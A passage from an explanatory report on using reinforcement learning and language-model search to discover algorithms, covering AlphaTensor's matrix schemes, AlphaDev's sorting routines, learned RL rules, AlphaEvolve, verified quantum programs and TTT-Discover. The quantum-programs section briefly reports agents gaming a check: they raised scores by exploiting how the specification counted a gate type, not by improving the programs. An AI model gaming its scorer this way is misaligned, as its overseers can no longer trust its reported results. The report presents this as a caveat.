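This problem is only partly neglected, though. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos showed in 2003 that greedy search is guaranteed to reach about 63% of the best possible spread under the standard models. According to the survey, the other reward-trained systems mostly improve on speed. One from 2020 matched the quality of earlier methods on much larger networks. Another, from 2021, allows for people who may decline to pass the message on, and runs much faster on large graphs than a comparable greedy search.

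Network games have had less attention. In one, each person decides whether to buy something that neighbours can share, such as a ladder. Everyone wants access to a ladder, but nobody wants to buy one if a neighbour already has. A stable outcome, or equilibrium, is therefore an independent set of owners in which everyone else has an owner next to them. The five-node graph has three of these: {A, D}, {A, E} and {B, C, E}. If a ladder costs 0.4 and access to one is worth 1, the first two each give a total benefit of 5 − 0.8 = 4.2 and the third gives 3.8.

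Darvariu and co-authors trained a network to copy a tree search and so build good equilibria one owner at a time. According to the survey, this method beat simulated annealing, side payments between neighbours, several simple rules, and best-response play, in which people take turns switching to whatever suits them best.

At least part of this problem can be written as an integer linear program, a form that exact solvers handle well. Each person has a variable that is 1 if they own a ladder and 0 otherwise. For every edge, the two people's variables add up to at most 1. For every person, their own variable and their neighbours' variables add up to at least 1. The goal is to minimise the total cost of the ladders. The survey advises using a solver for problems that can take this form, but doesn't list one among the rivals the method beat. The method also optimised fairness, which is harder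 to write this way, so reward training may have more to offer there.

Generic search also sometimes beats learned methods. The survey describes a 2021 system that learned to route traffic through computer networks. It beat standard shortest-path routing. Simulated annealing found better solutions than the system did, but took much longer.

### If specialists took up the problem

Decades of specialist work on tours and independent sets produced programs that reward-trained policies still can't match. It is an open question whether specialist work on robust graph construction would do the same. The 2024 survey can't settle this question because it covers only problems without a satisfactory algorithm, so a problem that specialists solved would no longer qualify. Darvariu and colleagues also acknowledge a lack of thorough comparisons with other methods beyond those in individual papers, which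 the developers of the learned methods wrote.

A specialist could greatly speed up the simulations used to score networks. Greedy search with the RNet-DQN scorer needs about 950,000 simulations to add one edge to a 100-node preferential-attachment graph, and well over 200 million to add the full budget of 248 edges. Each simulation re-examines the whole network after every removal. A faster program would run the removal order backwards, adding nodes one by one to an empty network and counting the separate pieces. This finds where the network would have broken in a single pass over the edges. For a network that survives 50 removals, this takes tens of times less work, and greedy search would gain the most because it spends nearly all its time on scoring. The time saved could be used to test two or three edges together, which would address the weakness that reward training exploits.

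The RNet-DQN team moved in this direction in 2023. For metro and internet backbone networks, where distance affects the cost of a link, they switched to a tree search that plans for one network at a time. They added a memory of the best solution so far, a rule that reduces the number of candidate edges, and simulations that account for cost. The survey reports that this version scaled to large networks much better than reinforcement learning without planning. It still learns only from the score, but much of the improvement probably comes from knowledge people built in.

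Reward training's lead over generic search would therefore probably shrink on a fixed, well-defined problem, and it could disappear. The lead has a better chance of lasting when the objective keeps changing. An operator may want to limit the length of new lines one year and protect hospitals the next, and a specialist algorithm built for the first objective may not work for the second. A learned policy would need a new scoring program and another training run. Training RNet-DQN took a few hours on 20-node networks.

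## New algorithms that can be written down and checked

Training RNet-DQN on a power grid produces new links for that grid and the weights of a neural network, but no written procedure that an engineer could apply to the next grid. Anyone can run a written procedure without the network, and a mathematician can try to prove that it always works. Researchers have tried to extract such procedures from trained networks, with modest results. They have had more success with tasks whose solution is itself a procedure.

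### Reading a rule out of a network

The messages in a graph network are long lists of numbers, so extraction usually starts by forcing them into a simpler form. *Algorithmic Concept-Based Explainable Reasoning* (2021) did this for networks that had learned classic graph algorithms by copying. Each node had to answer a few yes-or-no questions, and a second program then looked for a short logical formula linking the answers to the node's next state. For breadth-first search, such a formula could be

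reached next = reached now OR at least one neighbour reached now

which is the rule from the first section. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020) fitted ordinary equations to the messages instead, and so recovered the force laws behind simulations of moving particles.

Those networks learned from worked examples. For a policy trained on reward, the equivalent is to record its picks, describe every candidate by simple measurements such as its number of edges, and look for a short rule that predicts the pick. Wu and colleagues came close to this when they found that LTFT mostly followed the fewest-neighbours rule. Someone still has to score an extracted rule separately, because a rule that usually agrees with a policy can make a different series of choices. If the two agreed independently on 85% of steps, they would make the same 20 choices in a row only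 about 4% of the time. The fewest-neighbours rule did about as well as LTFT, but it was already known. So far, extraction from reward-trained policies seems to have produced mostly known rules and rough descriptions. The bubble sort that Yin's system produced was also known, and Dai and colleagues' account of how S2V-DQN picks nodes is too loose to program.

People can also pick up a strategy by watching. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. David Silver of DeepMind, quoted by Dharna and colleagues, says it rediscovered the standard corner openings, then dropped some of them in favor of its own, which top players now study and use. The experiment in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* tested whether such knowledge lasts. Groups that could learn from machine players at the start scored higher than all-human groups, and the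 advantage remained in the fourth generation of learners. Learning a strategy by watching doesn't prove anything about it, which is acceptable for a board game but not for a routine in a software library.

### Strassen's seven products

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Multiplying two of them is a basic step in graphics, scientific computing and neural networks. If one 2 × 2 matrix has the rows (a₁, a₂) and (a₃, a₄) and the other has the rows (b₁, b₂) and (b₃, b₄), the entries of the result are

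c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃
c₂ = a₁b₂ + a₂b₄
c₃ = a₃b₁ + a₄b₃
c₄ = a₃b₂ + a₄b₄

This takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen, a German mathematician, found a way to do it with seven:

m₁ = (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄)
m₂ = (a₃ + a₄)b₁
m₃ = a₁(b₂ − b₄)
m₄ = a₄(b₃ − b₁)
m₅ = (a₁ + a₂)b₄
m₆ = (a₃ − a₁)(b₁ + b₂)
m₇ = (a₂ − a₄)(b₃ + b₄)

c₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇
c₂ = m₃ + m₅
c₃ = m₂ + m₄
c₄ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆

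If the a's are 1, 2, 3, 4 and the b's are 5, 6, 7, 8, the seven products are 65, 35, −2, 8, 24, 22 and −30. Then c₁ = 65 + 8 − 24 − 30 = 19, which matches 1 × 5 + 2 × 7.

The saving requires 18 additions instead of four, so it isn't worthwhile for single numbers. But the a's and b's can be large blocks of a bigger matrix, and multiplying large blocks takes far more work than adding them. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so using the scheme at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Repeating this for N × N matrices makes the number of multiplications grow as N^2.81 instead of N³.

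A scheme like this is a sum of simple terms. A 4 × 4 × 4 cube of numbers, called a tensor, represents the multiplication, with one cell for each combination of an a, a b and a c. Cell (a₁, b₁, c₁) holds 1 because c₁ contains a₁b₁. The cells for the other seven products in the definition also hold 1, and the remaining 56 hold 0. A simple term consists of three lists of four numbers, u, v and w, and its value in cell (i, j, k) is uᵢ × vⱼ × wₖ.

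Strassen's algorithm multiplies a₁ by b₂ − b₄ to get m₃, then adds m₃ to c₂ and c₄. The lists for m₃ are therefore u = (1, 0, 0, 0), v = (0, 1, 0, −1) and w = (0, 1, 0, 1). The term puts 1 in the cells (a₁, b₂, c₂) and (a₁, b₂, c₄), and −1 in (a₁, b₄, c₂) and (a₁, b₄, c₄). Only the first of these four entries belongs in the cube, and other terms cancel the rest. For example, m₅ puts 1 in (a₁, b₄, c₂), which cancels the −1 there.

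Any set of terms that adds up to the cube gives a correct multiplication method that uses one multiplication per term. In general, finding the fewest terms for such a cube is NP-hard. When DeepMind took up the problem, nobody knew the minimum even for 3 × 3 matrices.

### The AlphaTensor game

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for terms into a single-player game. The player, AlphaTensor, learns through the same loop of tree search and imitation as AlphaZero. The game starts with the full cube. On each move, the player chooses u, v and w and subtracts their term from the cube. The game ends when every cell is 0.

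Each move earns −1, so Strassen's scheme scores −7 and the ordinary method −8. A game that runs out of moves gets a further penalty equal to an upper estimate of the number of terms still needed to finish. Failed games therefore get graded scores, whereas a reward only for complete schemes would have given no signal until the first success.

Scoring needs no reference solution, and the check is simple arithmetic. Once the cube is empty, the moves add up to the original cube. This proves that the scheme multiplies every pair of matrices of that size correctly, which testing on examples could not do.

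For 4 × 4 matrices modulo 2, where every entry is 0 or 1, each of a move's three lists has 16 entries, so there are 2⁴⁸ possible moves, or about 280 trillion. That is too many to examine, so the network proposes a sample of moves and the search considers only those. AlphaTensor also rates a position by its better possible outcomes instead of the average. This makes sense because the game involves no luck and only the best game matters, whereas a policy for planning tours has to do well on every map.

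AlphaTensor had no expert to imitate, so Fawzi and colleagues generated five million worked examples by adding up randomly chosen terms, which gives a cube with a known solution. Training on both these examples and the network's own games worked much better than training on either alone, even though the random cubes had different properties from the one it had to solve. The same method failed on the Andrews–Curtis puzzle, where positions scrambled from the solution were too easy.

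Fawzi and colleagues also had AlphaTensor play the same problem in about 100,000 different coordinate systems. Rewriting the cube in other coordinates, called a change of basis, doesn't change how many terms it needs, and anyone can translate a solution back. AlphaTensor had to find a short solution in only one version. This also widened the search, because a solution with permitted entries in one version could have entries outside the permitted set in another.

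A single network trained on all sizes up to 5 × 5 at once. Training took about a week on 64 cores of Google's AI chips, while 1,600 more machines played games.

### What AlphaTensor found

AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's scheme and the best known one for 3 × 3 matrices. Its most famous result is a scheme for 4 × 4 matrices that uses 47 products modulo 2, two fewer than Strassen's method applied twice. Modulo 2 means keeping only the remainder after division by 2, so 1 + 1 = 0. A scheme that relies on this cancellation fails for ordinary numbers. For ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor matched Strassen's 49 products but didn't improve on them.

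Two products out of 49 look like a small gain, but it compounds. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix splits into 4 × 4 arrangements of blocks five times before it reaches single numbers:

| Method | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64⁵ ≈ 1,074 million |
| Strassen, used twice per split | 49⁵ ≈ 282 million |
| AlphaTensor, modulo 2 | 47⁵ ≈ 229 million |

The largest gain that Fawzi and colleagues highlight in ordinary arithmetic cut the number of scalar multiplications used to multiply a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 one from 80 to 76. Combining the new schemes improved the record for more than 70 larger matrix sizes.

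AlphaTensor also found over 14,000 essentially different schemes with 49 products for ordinary 4 × 4 matrices. Previously people knew only the one built from Strassen's scheme.

The result closest to a textbook algorithm, a way to multiply a skew-symmetric matrix by a list of numbers, took some human work. In such a matrix, the entry in row i and column j is minus the entry in row j and column i. Fawzi and colleagues used AlphaTensor's reward-driven search to find methods for n × n matrices with n from 3 to 6. They noticed a pattern in the solutions, extended it to every n and proved that it works. The general method uses (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications. For n = 10 that is 54, compared with 90 for multiplying every non-zero entry. For large n it is about half the previous best and, to leading order, no method can do better.

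Fawzi and colleagues changed the reward in the same game to favor speed, subtracting each finished scheme's running time, measured on an Nvidia graphics processor or a Google chip. The resulting schemes used as many products as Strassen's and more additions, but they ran faster because the chip's compiler could merge the additions efficiently. A scheme tuned for one chip did less well on the other.

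People gave AlphaTensor the cube, which had long been the standard way to describe such methods, along with a list of permitted numbers, such as −2 to 2, and a limit on the size. Its search excluded methods that don't fit the cube or that need a fraction as an entry. Within those limits, the scheme with 47 products is a discovery in the strongest sense, because it was new and a person can write it down and check it.

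### Shorter schemes without a network

The records didn't last long. For 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2, AlphaTensor needed 96 products. Days after the paper appeared, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer, two mathematicians in Austria, published a scheme with 95. They then described a search that needs no learning, in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (2022). It looks for two terms in a correct scheme that share a list, such as u, and rewrites them:

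(u, v, w) + (u, v′, w′) = (u, v + v′, w) + (u, v′, w′ − w)

The right-hand side expands to the left-hand side, so the scheme stays correct. If w′ equals w, the last term is zero and the scheme has one fewer product. A computer can make millions of random rewrites until this happens. This search has a correct scheme at every step, whereas AlphaTensor starts with a full cube and may never empty it. In 2025, Moosbauer and Max Poole used a version of the search to multiply 5 × 5 matrices with 93 products in ordinary arithmetic, compared with 98 for AlphaTensor.

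The same year, DeepMind's later system AlphaEvolve got the 4 × 4 count down to 48 for complex numbers. For very large matrices, theorists already had methods with exponents of about 2.37, much lower than the 2.78 that follows from 47 products, but those methods are impractical. AlphaTensor's schemes were for sizes where a method might be worth running. OpenAI has since proved that the best possible exponent is 9/4 and formalised the exponent in the proof checker Lean, as Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026).

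AlphaTensor deserves credit for showing that the known algorithms could be improved. But the quick success of random rewriting suggests that AlphaTensor's results came less from reinforcement learning than from the cube and the exact check, which any search could use.

### Sorting in 17 instructions

AlphaDev, another DeepMind system, writes programs in assembly language, the low-level instructions that a processor executes. Typical instructions copy a value, compare two values, or copy a value only if the last comparison had a certain result. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) used AlphaDev in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* to look for short routines that sort three, four or five numbers. Programs that sort long lists split them into small pieces and call such routines repeatedly, so a tiny saving adds up.

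The state of the game is the program so far, plus the contents of memory and the processor's registers (its small, fast storage slots) after running that program on a set of test inputs. Each move adds one instruction. The reward depends partly on whether the outputs match the sorted lists and partly on speed, measured by either the program's length or its running time. Because a single wrong instruction can ruin a program, most random programs are useless.

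Timing a program is slow, so AlphaDev's network has a second output that predicts the running time. AlphaDev timed fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated.

A routine that only compares and moves values behaves the same way on all inputs with the same ordering, so testing one input per ordering can settle whether it is correct. Three numbers have 13 possible orderings, counting ties, and five have 541, so a computer can check them all. Mankowitz and colleagues published exhaustive tests with the routines. In the table, length means the number of instructions.

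| Routine | Best human version | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 numbers | 18 | 17 |
| Exactly 4 numbers | 28 | 28 |
| Exactly 5 numbers | 46 | 42 |
| Up to 3 numbers | 33 | 21 |
| Up to 4 numbers | 66 | 37 |
| Up to 5 numbers | 115 | 63 |

The gains in the last three rows are smaller than they look, because a shorter program with branches (jumps that depend on the data) isn't necessarily faster. When AlphaDev was optimized directly for speed, its routines for lists of varying length ran only about 4% to 6% faster than the human-written ones.

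The saved instruction in the routine for three numbers is easy to follow. The human version is a sorting network, a fixed series of steps that each compare two values and put them in order. The first step orders B and C. The rest of the routine then has to produce three outputs from A, B and C:

smallest = min(A, B, C)
middle = max(min(A, C), B)
largest = max(A, C)

After the first step B is never larger than C, so min(A, B, C) is the same as min(A, B). With A = 5, B = 2 and C = 7, both equal 2. The shorter expression takes one fewer instruction to compute. Mankowitz and colleagues call this shortcut the swap move. AlphaDev found a similar one, the copy move, for part of a routine that sorts eight numbers.

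The human routine for sorting up to four numbers checks the length of the list and calls a separate sorting network for two, three or four numbers. AlphaDev's routine instead sorts the first three numbers whenever there are more than two. If there is a fourth, it then puts that number in place with a simplified routine, which works because the first three are already in order.

In 2022 the maintainers of LLVM's standard C++ library, which millions of programmers use, accepted routines based on AlphaDev's. The new routines sorted lists of five numbers up to 70% faster and lists of more than 250,000 about 1.7% faster. Part of the gain came not from AlphaDev's new shortcuts but from removing branches from the library's code, which the older sorting networks could also have done.

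### How new the routines were

Critics pointed out that the routine for three numbers still makes the same three comparisons, and argued that AlphaDev had simplified a known algorithm without discovering anything about sorting. Soon after publication, the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos showed that the language model GPT-4 could identify the same unnecessary instruction when given the older code. Ullrich and Hack (2025), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, generated short sorting routines by systematic enumeration, without learning and with much less computation than AlphaDev used.

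Mankowitz and colleagues compared AlphaDev with a random search that edits programs and mostly keeps the improvements. Starting from nothing, the random search failed to find the best routines after trying up to 31 trillion programs, whereas AlphaDev tried at most 12 million. Starting from a near-optimal human program, the random search matched AlphaDev on all three fixed-length routines and used less computing. Reinforcement learning therefore had a clear advantage only when nobody supplied a good program or when the program needed branches. For programs with branches, AlphaDev's routines were faster even than those the random search found from a good start.

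They also proved by brute force that 17 is the minimum number of instructions in a routine for three numbers, using only the instructions available to AlphaDev. The search took more than three days and covered about 10³² programs, most of which pruning rules presumably eliminated in bulk. The method is too slow for four or more numbers.

AlphaDev started without example programs, but people chose which processor instructions it could use and wrote rules that removed equivalent or illegal programs. One rule requires the program to read memory locations in order. People also supplied the correct outputs, which any existing sorting program can produce.

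If an algorithm is an exact sequence of instructions, AlphaDev's results are discoveries in the strongest sense, because its sequence for sorting three numbers was shorter than the best human version and anyone can verify it. If an algorithm is a method of sorting, most of AlphaDev's fixed-length routines are refinements of known sorting networks, though there is a stronger case that its routine for up to four numbers is new. The critics are right that the ideas are small, but a small, correct improvement to heavily used code can be more useful than a clever idea that is never put into use.

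### Learning the learning rule

Researchers have also used reward to search for reinforcement learning algorithms. People devised the policy gradient and its critic, but in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Junhyuk Oh, Matteo Hessel and colleagues let a neural network learn what to predict and how to use the predictions.

*Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) gives a compact description of their rule, which is called Learned Policy Gradient. After a run, the rule's network works backwards from the last step. At each step, it reads the reward, the discount, whether the run ended, the probability that the policy gave to its choice, and the agent's predictions for the current and next states. It then outputs two targets, π̂ and ŷ, and the agent changes its weights θ by

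Δθ ∝ ∇ log π(a | s) × π̂ − α × ∇ D(y(s), ŷ)

Here y(s) is the agent's prediction, D measures how far it is from the target ŷ, and α sets the weight of the second part. If π̂ were the advantage and y were a prediction of total reward, this would be an ordinary policy gradient with a critic. But the network isn't required to use those quantities, and y is a list of numbers with no fixed meaning. The rule doesn't take the state as input, so it can train agents on very different games.

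Agents learn with the current rule, and an outer training loop then adjusts the rule in the direction that would have made them earn more reward. The 2020 rule was trained mostly on tiny tasks with few states, and agents then used it to learn to play Atari games that it had never been trained on. According to *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, it beat the policy gradient method A2C on a few Atari games but did worse overall.

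Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) scaled up this approach with DiscoRL, published in *Nature*. Each agent outputs a policy and a set of predictions, some with no predefined meaning, and a meta-network turns these outputs and the rewards into the loss that trains the agent. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, shares one meta-network, which starts out random.

| Rule | Trained on | Tested on unseen tasks from |
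|---|---|---|
| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | ProcGen (games with generated levels), DMLab-30 (3D mazes and similar tasks), Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |
| Disco103 | The same, plus ProcGen and DMLab-30 | Crafter (a survival game), NetHack (a dungeon game), Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) |

The rules outperformed the best existing methods or were competitive with them on these tests, and they got stronger as the researchers added training environments. Disco57 worked on games with different screens and controls, which is the best evidence that it is a general learning rule and not one specific to Atari. Oh and colleagues also found that its predictions carried information about upcoming events such as large rewards. This is partial extraction, since people learn something about what the rule uses but not how to write it down.

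DiscoRL's rules are neural networks, so they aren't discoveries in the strongest sense. The evidence for them is test scores, as it is for a learned heuristic for tours, although DiscoRL was tested on many more kinds of task. Someone can copy a rule's weights and use it, but nobody can prove it will work on a new task.

### Who sets the search space

Joel Lehman, an AI researcher, raised the more basic objection that a search can find only algorithms within the space its designers chose. He considers the new search space the main conceptual advance in the 2025 work. It had to be wide enough to include new ideas and smooth enough for training to improve the learning rule in small steps. It excluded radically different kinds of reinforcement learning, and including them would take new human insight. The search also leaves open how to design a good reward, which Lehman counts among the hardest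 problems in the field.

The objection is correct, but it also applies to AlphaTensor's cube and AlphaDev's instruction set, and both spaces contained algorithms that people had missed. It does mean that such a system could not replace the researchers who set it up, because DiscoRL's designers decided that agents learn by moving their outputs towards targets, chose the inputs to the meta-network, and picked the training games.

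Disco103 did less well in independent tests in 2026 than in its original benchmarks. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) trained small agents on six tasks with Disco103 and with DQN, the deep Q-learning method that DeepMind introduced for Atari. DQN had the higher average on four tasks and Disco103 on two, though one of Disco103's leads was small compared with the variation between agents. The agents received a few numbers as input instead of images and trained for only four million steps, so this isn't a fair test of what Disco103 was made for. But a general learning rule should ideally work on small problems as well as large ones.

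The computing power required is another obstacle. Training Disco103 took 2,048 cores of Google's AI chips for 60 hours, according to Gaspard, who tried to use less by working with 16 games generated from random neural networks. The resulting rule beat the untrained version on all 26 games tested but scored below DQN on all six human-designed tasks.

In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) changed parts of Disco103 to see the effect. The rule carries a memory from one update to the next. In Catch, a game of catching a falling ball, agents learned well when Luo multiplied all rewards by anything from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo erased the memory after every update, they learned well only with multipliers from 1 to 1,000, so the memory apparently helps the rule handle small rewards.

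Luo also reversed the controls partway through training. Disco103 seemed to adapt better than DQN, but the two methods stored different amounts of old experience. When Luo made the amounts equal, DQN did slightly better.

### Learned rules that people can read

A learned rule is easier to turn into a formula if the search covers only one small part of an algorithm. *Mirror Learning*, a theoretical framework from 2022, describes methods such as PPO as maximising the advantage minus a penalty, called the drift, for moving away from the old policy. For PPO the drift follows directly from the clipping formula. With r as the ratio of the new probability to the old one,

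drift = r × A − min(r × A, clip(r) × A) = max(0, (r − clip(r)) × A)

In the vertex cover example, node b has an advantage of 0.5 and the limit is 1.2. Raising the node's probability by 50% gives a drift of (1.5 − 1.2) × 0.5 = 0.15, which exactly cancels the gain beyond the limit.

*Discovered Policy Optimisation* describes a search for a better drift. A network learned this penalty from reward, and the researchers then studied its behaviour and wrote a formula that imitates the useful parts. The formula needs no network, and it matched the best existing methods on simulated robots in a test suite called Brax. This goes further than any of the extractions from graph policies, because it produced a new algorithm that people could program from its description. This was possible because the function was small enough to study and the theory defines which drift functions are safe to use. The drawback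 was a narrow search, since people had designed everything except the drift.

Researchers now also skip the extraction step by having language models write the learning rule as code. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), each candidate is a runnable training procedure built around a loss function, while the policy network, optimiser and training loop stay fixed. People can read such a rule, but it may not work well on new problems. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested learning algorithms written by language-model agents on datasets the agents had never seen. The algorithms often did worse on these than on the datasets used to develop them.

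## Language models that search for algorithms against a score

AlphaTensor's network started with random weights, so everything it learned about matrix multiplication came from its own games and from generated examples. A language model has already been trained on textbooks, research papers and a huge number of programs, so it can write out Strassen's scheme or Dijkstra's algorithm before anyone scores its output. When it looks for a new algorithm, reward alone may guide the search, but the search also draws on what the model learned from that text.

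A baseline in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this head start can help. In it, gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, made 25,600 independent attempts at a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955. The problem is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal sets so that no difference between a number in one set and a number in the other comes up too often. In the best possible split, the most common difference comes up about c × n times, but nobody knows c exactly. People had proved that c is at most 0.380927, and AlphaEvolve had lowered this bound to 0.380924. The best of the 25,600 attempts lowered it to 0.380906, even though no attempt used another's score.

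Most systems also use the score to choose which earlier programs the model builds on, to adjust the model's weights during the search, or to train the model before the search begins.

### Evolving programs with fixed weights

In AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, a person supplies a scorer and a starting program. The system picks a program from its store, usually one with a high score but sometimes a weaker one, and puts it in a prompt with its score and other earlier attempts. The language model writes a changed version, the scorer runs it, and the system stores the result. The prompts improve over time, but the model's weights never change.

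For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that searches for terms, whereas AlphaTensor had chosen them one at a time. The starting program used a standard numerical method that adjusts all the lists u, v and w a little at a time until their terms add up to the cube. One of the improved programs found the 48-product scheme for 4 × 4 matrices, which uses complex numbers. Multiplying the 1,024 × 1,024 matrices in the last section with this scheme takes 48⁵, or about 255 million, multiplications, compared with 282 million for Strassen's method. The scheme is as easy to check as AlphaTensor's, regardless of what the language model knew beforehand.

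### Quantum programs that come with proofs

A scorer can test a sorting routine by running it, but nobody can yet run a quantum program that needs thousands of reliable qubits (the quantum version of bits). Ordinary computers can simulate only small or restricted quantum programs. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a proof instead of a test run.

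People first write a specification in Lean that defines what the program must do and how to measure the resources it uses. Teams of agents running on Google's Gemini 4 then write the program, a claim about its resource use, and proofs that both are correct. A separate verifier checks the proofs and confirms that the agents haven't changed the specification. For most tasks, resource use is the number of qubits times the number of T gates, which are demanding to run on error-corrected machines. Shirobokov and colleagues describe no changes to the model's weights during the search, so the resource measurements only guided which programs the agents built on.

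| Task | Earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing the arcsine of a 25-bit number | over 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | over 290 times |
| How fusion fuel slows a fast particle | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times |
| A light-driven reaction in a 47-atom molecule | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.2 times |
| Energies of an enzyme that breaks down medicines | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 times |

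The largest improvement, on the arcsine task, depended least on formal proof. The agents first used only gates that an ordinary computer can simulate, so they could test each candidate in seconds. This stage alone produced a program that uses about 1/260 of the resources of the published 2018 method. Lifting the restriction and relying on proofs in Lean reduced resource use by a further 11%. On the other three tasks, nobody could have tested the programs, so the proofs were essential.

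Some of the ideas came from earlier papers. In the enzyme task, the main saving came from combining the usual binary code with a method that gives each term of the calculation its own qubit. An earlier paper had found that method slightly worse than the standard approach and suggested mixing the two. In the task of searching a list with several queries at once, part of the gain also came from combining published ideas, but the largest savings came from a mechanism that Shirobokov and colleagues call new.

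A program can provably meet its specification without doing what people intended. Some agents improved their scores by exploiting the way the specification counted one type of gate rather than by improving the program, and the researchers had to revise the specification. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Lean-QuantumAlg*, a framework that separates what Lean checks from what people have to review. Once people had audited the shared framework, they had to review the statements in less than 1% of the source code imported by each of nine known quantum algorithms.

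### Training on the one problem that matters

Yuksekgonul and colleagues went further with TTT-Discover (TTT stands for "test-time training"), which updates the model's weights while it works on a problem. In each of 50 rounds, the system picks eight earlier solutions and the model writes 64 new attempts from each. A program scores all 512, and the weights get one reinforcement learning update. A run costs about $500. At the end, the researchers keep the best solution and no longer need the trained model.

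As in AlphaTensor's game, only the best attempt counts, so the average reward is the wrong thing to maximise. Suppose that the fastest known program takes 2,000 microseconds. Getting down to 1,900 may need a real breakthrough, but ordinary training would give the two almost the same reward. TTT-Discover instead maximises

log(average of e^(βR))

where R is the reward and β sets how strongly the best attempts dominate. An attempt's advantage then becomes

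A = e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR)) − 1

apart from a small penalty for moving far from the original model. Here are four attempts from the same starting solution, with β = 4:

| Reward | Ordinary advantage | TTT-Discover's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.38 | −0.94 |
| 0 | −0.38 | −0.94 |
| 0.5 | +0.13 | −0.54 |
| 1 | +0.63 | +2.41 |

Ordinary training would make both of the last two attempts more likely, while TTT-Discover makes only the best one more likely. It also adjusts β for each starting solution, because a fixed value either makes early training unstable or gives almost no signal once improvements become small.

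How a score is converted into a reward also matters. For the Erdős problem, the reward is proportional to 1 divided by the bound, so lowering the bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876 raises that fraction only from 2.6252 to 2.6255. *CURIO* (2026), which also trains a model during the search, uses the same inverse on several tasks but the cubic reward 3ℓ³ on one, where ℓ rises as the bound improves. With the cubic reward, a small gain near ℓ = 1 raises the reward four times as much as an equal gain near ℓ = 0.5.

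The table compares TTT-Discover with its rivals on four tasks. The autocorrelation problem is about how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. The graphics-chip task is to speed up a step of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. In the planning contest, contestants write a program that decides which machines to buy, and when, over 500 turns.

| Task | Best by people | Best earlier AI | Best of 25,600 attempts | TTT-Discover |
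|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős bound (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| Second autocorrelation bound (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Graphics-chip routine, microseconds (lower is better) | 1,371 | none | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Planning contest, millions of points (higher is better) | 847.67 | 848.37 | 772.43 | 848.41 |

The results in the last two rows are algorithms in the sense used in earlier sections, because each is a program that anyone can run without the model. The results in the first two rows are mathematical objects that a program found. TTT-Discover did worse than AlphaEvolve on the second row, and it beat the previous AI in the contest by only a tiny margin.

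Yuksekgonul and colleagues also switched off parts of the system on the graphics-chip task:

| Weight updates | Builds on earlier solutions | Best time, microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 5,352 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | No | 5,329 |
| TTT-Discover's objective | No | 5,274 |
| None | Yes | 2,061 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Yes | 1,986 |
| TTT-Discover's objective | Yes | 1,203 |

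Building on earlier solutions made the best routine 2.6 times faster without any training. Training made it another 1.7 times faster, but only with the objective that favours the best attempts. Training had almost no effect when every attempt started from scratch. These results appear to come from single runs on one task, so the small differences mean little, but the large ones suggest that neither training nor building on earlier solutions works well alone.

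Training a large model for every problem is expensive. *Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small model to propose changes in words, which a large model with fixed weights turns into code. In a test on packing irregular shapes, this cost about $120 and scored 83.2 out of 100, while training the large model directly cost $283 and scored 83.7.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that their method works only when the reward is graded, which rules out yes-or-no questions such as whether a proof is correct. They describe how AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving theorems, handled this limitation in 2024 by training first on easier variants of each hard problem, written by a language model.

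### Training on many problems beforehand

A model can also learn from reward before being used on the problem of interest. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with reinforcement learning before releasing it, so the model had some reward training even in the rows of the last table with no weight updates.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *NPG-Muse*, did this with three NP-hard graph problems: the travelling salesperson problem, finding the largest clique (a group of nodes that all have edges to each other), and finding the fewest edits that turn one graph into another. A larger model, QwQ-32B, wrote solutions to small examples, and a program kept 9,000 that were correct. Wang and colleagues trained two smaller models to copy these solutions, including the reasoning. The models then reasoned at great length and often repeated themselves, so the researchers trained them by reward in a second stage.

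The method in this stage was GRPO, a relative of PPO that needs no critic. It samples several answers to the same problem, here eight, and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. An optimal tour earns 2, an invalid one −1, and a valid tour of length d earns

0.5 × (shortest length / d)²

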